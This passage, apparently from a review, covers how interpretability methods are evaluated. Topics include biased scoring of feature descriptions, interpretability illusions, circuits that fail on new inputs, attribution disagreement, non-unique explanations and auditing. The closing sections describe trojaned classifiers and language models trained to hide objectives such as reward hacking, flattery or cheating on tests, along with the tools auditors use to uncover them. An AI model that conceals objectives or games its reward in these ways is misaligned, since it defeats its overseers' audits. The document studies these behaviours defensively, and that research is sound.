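Perhaps the most common way to check a description is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the description fits. This measures only the first column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet" despite being too broad. The second column gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. Only the overlap, which is the number of images that both activate the neuron and fit the description divided by the number that do either, scores the correct description, "pet", above the others.

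Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. They made a correct concept too narrow by removing half of its labels, or too broad by adding wrong ones, and tested whether the score fell. Only 5 of 18 measures passed both checks, including correlation and the overlap measure in the table.

A proper test of an explanation needs ordinary inputs as well as the ones that activate a neuron most, so people have to label far more inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of one such study from $108,000 to $720, mainly by choosing more carefully which images to show people.

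The way a test is built can also give away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored scores from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of internal features. In one of its tests, of the kind Heap and colleagues used, a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description. The software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in texts that did not activate the feature and 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, reached an accuracy of 0.969. The language models, which had read the descriptions, reached 0.838. On 500 new features, a version of the rule without that number scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

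The tests that predict activations had a similar flaw. Most stored examples were 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so always predicting a peak at the ninth token gave a correlation of 0.732 without any description.

Chen then cut texts at random places to remove this clue. Over 49 features of GPT-2 small, predictions based on the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations, compared with 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. So the descriptions predict some of the variation in activations, but far from all of it. Some of the shortfall may be due to errors by the model that made the predictions. Chen found no sign that the language models had been counting marks, and does not claim that published rankings of descriptions are wrong. But a high score on such a test is poor evidence unless the researcher also reports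 how well a rule that ignores the description would do.

### Interpretability illusions

Even a fair test may cover only one kind of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In one dataset, the sentences that activated it most seemed related to song titles. The top sentences from Wikipedia suggested a second meaning, and those from a collection of books suggested a third. Many other neurons behaved similarly.

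One possible cause is that a neuron responds to a concept consistently within one dataset but not across all text. Each description could then be accurate for the sentences it was based on but useless for another dataset. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, now use "interpretability illusion" for any plausible explanation that fails on broader data. They recommend testing every explanation on kinds of input that were not used to produce it.

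Interventions can also mislead. Researchers often patch a single direction in a layer's activations and check whether the output changes as expected. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The direction then seems to represent the property being studied, although the network does not rely on it for ordinary inputs. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects to the word "illusion", arguing that these effects are almost unavoidable in networks that spread information over many neurons, and are "simply facts about how networks work". That may be right, but a successful patch isn't enough to predict what the network will do without the patch.

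### Circuits on new inputs

Researchers usually find a circuit by choosing a task, collecting examples of it and averaging each component's effect over those examples. One much-studied task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the published circuit for this task can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

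In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how common this is. For each of four tasks, they wrote variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three language models, then tested it on the other variants. They counted a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain.

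| Task | Both circuits work on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the worst example that Rai and colleagues describe, Qwen2.5-7B reads a list of objects and boxes. A circuit found with questions about the first object reproduced 93% of the model's behaviour on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. This task supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect it. Failure in only one direction is less worrying than it looks, because a circuit for a harder variant may include what an easier one needs. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two.

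Repeated sequences were the exception, with no failures. Induction heads perform this task, and researchers understand their mechanism unusually well. Makou and colleagues found a similar result for copying in five Pythia models. They identified 75 circuits by running searches on tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits contained different connections but worked across the whole range. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. So a circuit can generalise to other inputs even if a new search on those inputs would return different connections, and only a test on them can show whether it does.

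A circuit can score well on mixed data by combining separate mechanisms for different inputs. Rai and colleagues combined addition and the box task in one dataset and looked for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, where 1 means a full match with the model. Yet the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was mostly a collection of parts from these two circuits, and a researcher could easily have mistaken it for one mechanism.

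Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping cleanly separated different tasks. For two variants of the same task, it helped mainly when neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For other pairs of variants, it was not consistently better than grouping at random.

### Predicting which sums a model gets wrong

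Circuits have also predicted behaviour successfully. Language models that can add 44 and 22 in digits often fail when the same sum is written in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 addition and subtraction problems. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

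For each model, they used attribution patching to find the 1% of neurons that mattered most for problems in digits. They then measured how much the model relied on those neurons for each problem in words. It relied on them more when it answered correctly, and this relation was statistically significant for 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The method doesn't need the correct answers, because it uses the model's own output.

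The model's use of the neurons predicts failures better than successes. When the model hardly used them, it almost always got the answer wrong, but when it did use them, it could still fail for other reasons. This would help someone decide which answers to check by hand.

However, a much simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, often predicted correctness as well as use of the neurons did, or better. In Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty explained 11.9% of the variation in correctness for English and 20.4% for Spanish, while use of the neurons explained 11.0% and 5.3%. The neurons still added some information that uncertainty lacked.

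de Varda and colleagues did not work out what the neurons compute, and say they have no theory of why the method succeeds. Their result is therefore evidence that scores for components can predict some failures on new inputs, while the case for descriptions of what components compute still depends on much simpler examples, such as induction heads.

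## Whether different methods agree on one explanation

Two attribution methods will probably give different explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two of them usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed a bankruptcy pushing the model towards refusal and another showed it pushing towards approval.

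The interviewees did not mind that the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different quantities. They cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Suppose two methods give a refused applicant the following invented scores, and all other inputs score lower:

| Input | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
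| Debt | −5 | −4 |
| Income | −3 | +3 |
| Missed payments | −2 | −1 |
| Years in the job | +1 | +2 |

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Inputs in both top fours | 4 of 4 |
| Sign agreement | Those that also have the same sign | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Those that also have the same rank | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Those with the same rank and sign | 1 of 4 |
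| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 5 of 6 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the two orders, from −1 to 1 | 0.8 |

A bank could truthfully report anything from 25% to 100% agreement here, so a claim that two methods "agree" means little without the measure.

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders (a correlation of 0.001), while LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored larger patches, had a correlation of 0.90.

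In a second study, 25 participants compared conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. They justified about a third of their choices by citing a method's theory or publication date, and another third by citing how well the scores matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one. The paper's best-known figure is that 86% had no principled way to resolve disagreements, but it comes from only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

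### Different questions or a wrong answer

Two methods can disagree and both be right. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂

at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 10. The gradients are 2 and 1, so x₁ comes first. Gradient times input gives 2 and 10, so x₂ comes first. The output is more sensitive to a small change in x₁, but x₂ contributes more of its current value.

Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found seems to be between two groups of methods. On the data about defendants, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different groups consistently disagreed.

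Sarpong and Commey therefore propose checking three things before calling a disagreement real:

1. Both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. They use the same baseline and the same definition of an absent input.
3. Neither result changes much with more samples or steps.

A failure at the third step is an actual error, which more computing power can fix. The other two failures mean the methods were measuring different things.

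Sarpong and Commey go further and state as a principle that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". This is slightly too strong, because disagreement can also reflect the model. With the same baseline, exact Integrated Gradients and Shapley values always agree if each input contributes to the output separately. For applicant A, the two methods gave debt −1.8 and −2, so the difference shows that debt interacts with another input.

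*GRANITE* (2026) uses this connection. It attributes disagreement to how methods treat absent inputs and interactions, and looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. In the loan network, one such region contains everyone whose debts exceed a year's income. The burden neuron is active for all of them, so debt and missed payments don't interact there. The two methods therefore agree as long as the baseline is also in the region.

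*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. Users would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement doesn't make an explanation sufficient. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agreed perfectly about the AND bank and the OR bank, yet an applicant couldn't learn from either method whether paying off the debts would help.

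### Two ways to compute the same output

Functional interpretability can have this problem too. A network carries out one definite computation, but people can simplify that computation in more than one way.

Suppose a bank sends an application to a human reviewer if exactly one of two credit agencies, A and B, reports a default. Logicians call this function XOR. A network could compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", by checking whether either agency reports a default and then excluding cases where both do. It could also compute "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", by checking separately for a default reported only by A and one reported only by B.

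| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The results are identical, but the intermediate steps differ. "A or B" and "A and B" have the same values whichever agency reports the default, while the values of "A and not B" and "B and not A" depend on which agency reports it.

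Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation would meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility, including one that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" first identifies 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. It then assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit and keeps every assignment consistent with the activations. The circuits have an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

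For example, a neuron with activation A + B produces 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the four rows of the table. It can be interpreted as an OR gate if activations above 0.5 count as "on", or as an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The interpretation chosen for one neuron restricts those of later neurons, but many combinations remain.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that might implement them. They tested each possible match by swapping activations between inputs, as in causal abstraction. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

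Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell when a network had to learn more logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity for each.

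The totals don't show how different the explanations are, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. The exact formula A + B is also unique, and ambiguity arises only when someone replaces it with a simpler label. But this uniqueness doesn't help much with a large network, because nobody can read its exact formulas.

### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may be misleading, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. As a small test at larger scale, they trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

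*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

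Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

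Each neuron pushed the model some way towards "Simba", and these effects mostly added up, so any subset with a large enough combined effect could change the answer. The different subsets may therefore not be rival mechanisms. An explanation that names four of the neurons may be correct about those four but mislead readers into thinking the others don't matter.

Makou and colleagues' findings on copying circuits support a similar interpretation, since even repeated searches on the same kind of tokens returned different connections for the same computation. The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy a token from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised token after another. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests correctly found two mechanisms. Different circuit diagrams are therefore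 not enough to show that a model works in different ways.

The results also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and layers of neurons, were consistent across examples of a task but overlapped heavily with those for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

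### Autoencoders trained from different starting points

Researchers must find internal features before they can describe a circuit of them, and sparse autoencoders don't always find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the two autoencoders' features one to one, making the matched features as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

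By this standard, two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, an average of about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. A researcher who fails to find a dangerous concept in one autoencoder might therefore have found it in another trained from a different starting point.

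Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more features. An older design that penalises the total strength of the active features was more consistent than the TopK design.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025), a position paper, argues that researchers should aim for consistent features and reports a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. The score is the average similarity between matched features, not the percentage of features that were shared.

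In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments more often than descriptions of stable features did (38.9% against 11.3%). Stable features more often represented phrases or broader meanings.

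Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. A surveyor can describe a flat field with axes pointing north and east, or north-east and north-west. Both pairs locate every point, and neither is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that autoencoders often make a similarly arbitrary choice of directions.

They also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, these had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders. This is a practical improvement, but consistency alone does not show that the features are the model's own, since every run could produce the same error.

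Barez and colleagues recommend reporting how many features recur across runs, and presenting an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only needs to be useful. Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of autoencoders, whose features they call a "pragmatically useful decomposition". But usefulness depends on the task. Both XOR formulas work equally well for predicting which applications go to a reviewer. An engineer who wants to stop the network from using agency B's reports, however, needs to know which neurons to change, and these differ between the competing explanations.

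A second reply is to adopt stricter standards. Yavuz gives an example in which an extra test eliminated the explanation that 12 neurons in a smaller model represent the right capital city. Setting these neurons to zero seemed to support that explanation, because it reduced the model's preference for the right capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, so there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital.

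Méloux and colleagues doubt that favoring simplicity will narrow the candidates to one explanation. In their experiments, more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the smallest circuit, and it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation because it used one extra neuron. They are more hopeful about a full version of causal abstraction, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component, but they do not show that this would produce a unique explanation.

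*Explanatory pluralism*, a position in the philosophy of science, holds that several explanations of the same thing can be legitimate because they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. For example, an explanation of a refusal that cites debt can be legitimate alongside one that cites neurons. Pluralism is a good answer to much of the disagreement between attribution methods. It is a weaker answer to Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same way of simplifying.

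They also mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions from different basic quantities. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can ordinarily translate between the two, but nobody can work out which agency reported a default from the values of "A or B" and "A and B". The two XOR formulas therefore make different claims about what the network keeps track of. Both could still be true if the network does the calculation twice, once each way.

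Rai and colleagues add that a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. In that case, too, several explanations could be right, because each circuit may be correct for some of the examples.

### An auditor with one explanation

An auditor usually receives one explanation, often from the company under audit. The company may have tried several methods and submitted the most flattering result. It could also choose between models in the same way. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, using 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three highest-scoring inputs differed. In one example, sex was among the top three for a logistic regression but not for a collection of decision trees, so only the regression's explanation would raise a concern about discrimination. Both explanations may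 be correct, because the models differ.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines what happens when two competent analysts study the same model with the same software but choose different reasonable settings. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of a high-risk system's "general logic", and a company might submit a circuit as evidence. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name, and varied seven settings, including the type of ablation and the measure of success. A fixed program converted each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

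Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. The chance that two of them produced different statements is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of combinations that produced a statement and n_c is the number that produced statement c. F was 73.2%. The most common statement placed a large circuit in the early layers (41.1%), and the second most common placed a small one in the late layers (28.5%). Standardising the measure of success, the most influential choice, still left F at 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, it was 27.1%.

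Unlike Makou and colleagues, Mahale found that the circuits were not interchangeable, because they succeeded on different examples. But a third of them contained only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Few researchers would accept such a circuit as an explanation, so the 73.2% figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. The study also covers only one old, small model and one task.

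Mahale's proposed remedy is sensible whatever the exact figure. A company would list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report how many support its statement. An auditor who tolerates 20% disagreement would require at least 80% support, and the most common statement about GPT-2 small had 41.1%. The auditor would not have to decide which settings are correct, but people could still disagree about which ones belong on the list.

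Non-uniqueness weakens claims that a network doesn't use certain information more than claims that it does. Suppose a bank's engineers report that a group of neurons infers ethnicity and contributes to refusals. The auditor can test this by intervening on those neurons, and if the report is right, it doesn't matter that another group does the same. But if the engineers present a circuit that doesn't use ethnicity and conclude that the network doesn't either, one valid circuit is not enough evidence, because another circuit in the same network may use it.

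## Finding hidden faults in an audit

When an auditor's tool finds nothing wrong with a bank's neural network, the network may be sound or the tool may have missed a fault. Researchers can tell these cases apart if they plant the fault themselves. They then give the network to people or an AI agent who don't know what the fault is, and count how often each tool helps them find it.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

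Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, 2023). Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when its trigger appears. The researchers planted the trojans by adding triggers to about one in 3,000 training images and changing those images' labels. When the trigger was an ordinary object, they instead relabelled photographs that already contained it.

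| Type of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley face: "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant skin: "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that happens to be in the photograph | Fork: "cicada" | 31–43% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would hardly have revealed the trojans.

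The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on the easy task of highlighting one of the patches when it was in plain view in an image. They scored each method by the correlation between its map and the patch's true position, and used an edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME and three other methods scored slightly higher than the edge detector on average. The rest, including Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, did not. Occlusion may do less well on other faults, because it tends to miss very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

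The second, harder task was to synthesise images that revealed the trigger without using any examples of it. Seven existing methods and two new ones were tested. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time, and none helped them find the style trojans.

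Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis achieves more than attribution while needing less to work from. That seems right, although the two tasks had different measures of success. The researchers did not ask people to find a trojan using attribution maps, and someone who already has a photograph with a smiley face pasted onto it has little need for a map to notice it.

The result is also only a partial success for functional interpretability. Some of the best methods search for a patch that makes the whole network give the wrong answer, and they don't describe any component. The researchers synthesised images for the ten inner neurons that most raised the score of the wrong class. These images helped people less than those synthesised for the output neuron, probably because several neurons recognise a trigger together and many neurons linked to a class have nothing to do with the trojan.

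### The 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) opened the task to other teams in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. One challenge was to beat the best earlier result, in which people chose the right trigger 49% of the time, and one team, Yun and colleagues, did so. The other was to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, by any means.

| Entry | Approach | Secret triggers found |
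|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Natural images that act on the network like synthesised patches | 1 of 4 |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Varied synthesised images of each class | 3 of 4 |
| Moore and colleagues | Synthesised triggers, then captioned and redrawn by other AI models | 3 of 4 |
| Nicolson | Testing the network's sensitivity to named concepts | 4 of 4 |
| Yun and colleagues | An image generator trained to produce patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |

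Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, needs no images of the trigger. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the network's activations and calculates

sensitivity = v · ∇ₐf_c

where ∇ₐf_c is the gradient of the score for class c with respect to the activations. This is an attribution to an internal feature, and it is quick enough to try long lists of words. Nicolson then looked for concepts to which the trojaned network was much more sensitive than a clean network trained on the same classes.

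Yun and colleagues also used a clean network for comparison. Auditors seldom have one, so both perfect scores probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice. Once again, no one identified the style trojans.

### Faults that the user does not suspect

Attribution's reputation as a debugging tool comes largely from cases like one in which LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately reproduced this kind of fault by pasting all the birds in a training set onto a sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate on the backgrounds alone, and attribution maps highlighted the background.

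The maps were less useful for finding mislabelled training images. An image's map looked much the same whether the network had learned from the right label or the wrong one.

Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a classifier for sale. With gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. People firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

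In these tests the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when users don't know where to look. For one test, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. An engineer will not see the tag highlighted in attribution maps of X-rays that lack it, and has no reason to choose an X-ray with a tag without having thought of tags as a possible problem.

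A second problem was that the maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. The table shows each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical.

| Task | Method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
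| Dog breeds | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the sound network slightly better than it matched the faulty one. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would therefore still need to remove the tag and check whether the prediction changed.

The researchers also compared maps of images without the tag. For gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the faulty network's maps were only weakly similar to the sound network's (0.32–0.42). They conclude that attribution fails to reveal unknown faults, but these figures suggest that the maps did change. However, an engineer with one network has nothing to compare it with, and a strange-looking map doesn't identify the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such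 differences and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for unknown faults.

A study with 200 participants tested what people could do with the explanations. Half received a warning about possible faults. The table gives their median willingness to recommend a faulty dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
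|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

When people weren't warned, none of the three explanations led them to reject the classifier, though all three made them less confident in it. TCAV, which Nicolson built on to develop TextCAVs, did best, but only among people who already knew what kinds of fault to consider.

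### The auditing game

Language models present a different problem, because a fault may appear only in a conversation that nobody has thought to start. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams then tried to discover the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

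The game shows that people can uncover an objective that a model conceals. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes such audits as combining behavioural tests, analysis of training data and sparse autoencoders. One model and four teams are not enough to determine which tool was responsible for the success, and researchers cannot repeat the game with the same teams, who now know the answer.

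### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. There were two ways of planting each behaviour:

- **Transcripts:** the model learned from conversations in which an assistant behaved that way.
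- **Documents:** the model learned from 40,000 invented documents that described its behaviour.

The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

In each run, the agent could chat with a model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

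| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Reading transcripts from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all *black-box*, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They did well when another AI model wrote the prompts, up to 100 at a time, but were no better than chat alone when the agent had to write its own.

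Five tools were *white-box*, meaning they read or changed activations. Two pushed activations in a chosen direction. The others were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, and *activation oracles*, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. With the weaker method of concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but it stayed at about 34% for models trained on transcripts. With the stronger method, they lowered the agent's average success rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points for the two kinds of training data.

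Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any group of models, but they helped in some cases. For example, one model argued against laws to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

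In another case, the autoencoder found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap*. The success rates therefore depend on the agent and how the evidence is presented, as well as on the tool. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not one of the strongest models, so a better agent might get more from the same autoencoder.

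The black-box result also depends on how the faults were trained into the models. Continuing plain text succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Given the overall average of 58.0%, its success rate on the models trained on transcripts must have been about 31%. A model that has learned about its own behaviour from documents is likely to write similar documents when asked to continue a text, and few real faults would be this easy to find.

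None of the 13 configurations included input attribution, so AuditBench provides no evidence about whether it would help to audit language models. AuditBench may have omitted attribution because it explains an output that someone already has, while the agent's main difficulty was finding an output worth explaining. If the agent had already found an oddly flattering answer, attribution might have pointed to the words "I work at Anthropic" in the question. Testing this would be a reasonable experiment, but it remains to be done.

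### Comparing a model with its peers

In July 2026 Wu and Che published a more favourable result for functional methods. Their idea is that an auditor should not have to study a new model's features from scratch, because most of them resemble those of earlier models. The method has four steps:

1. Train one sparse dictionary of internal features, the *reference atlas*, on the activations of four existing models.
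2. For the new model, learn only a matrix D that converts the atlas's feature strengths z into the new model's activations h.
3. Calculate what the atlas cannot reconstruct, r = h − Dz.
4. Train a small sparse autoencoder on r alone.

Features that all the models share, such as those for common words and typical assistant phrases, mostly end up in Dz. The autoencoder in step 4 can then represent what is specific to the new model.

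Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert, defend ancient astronomy, and advocate belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in r by how much more active each was in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the highest-ranked such feature came 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a *crosscoder*, a dictionary shared between two models. They did not run this comparison on Qwen. When they suppressed the six most relevant directions, the planted objectives disappeared from the answers, though some answers became generic.

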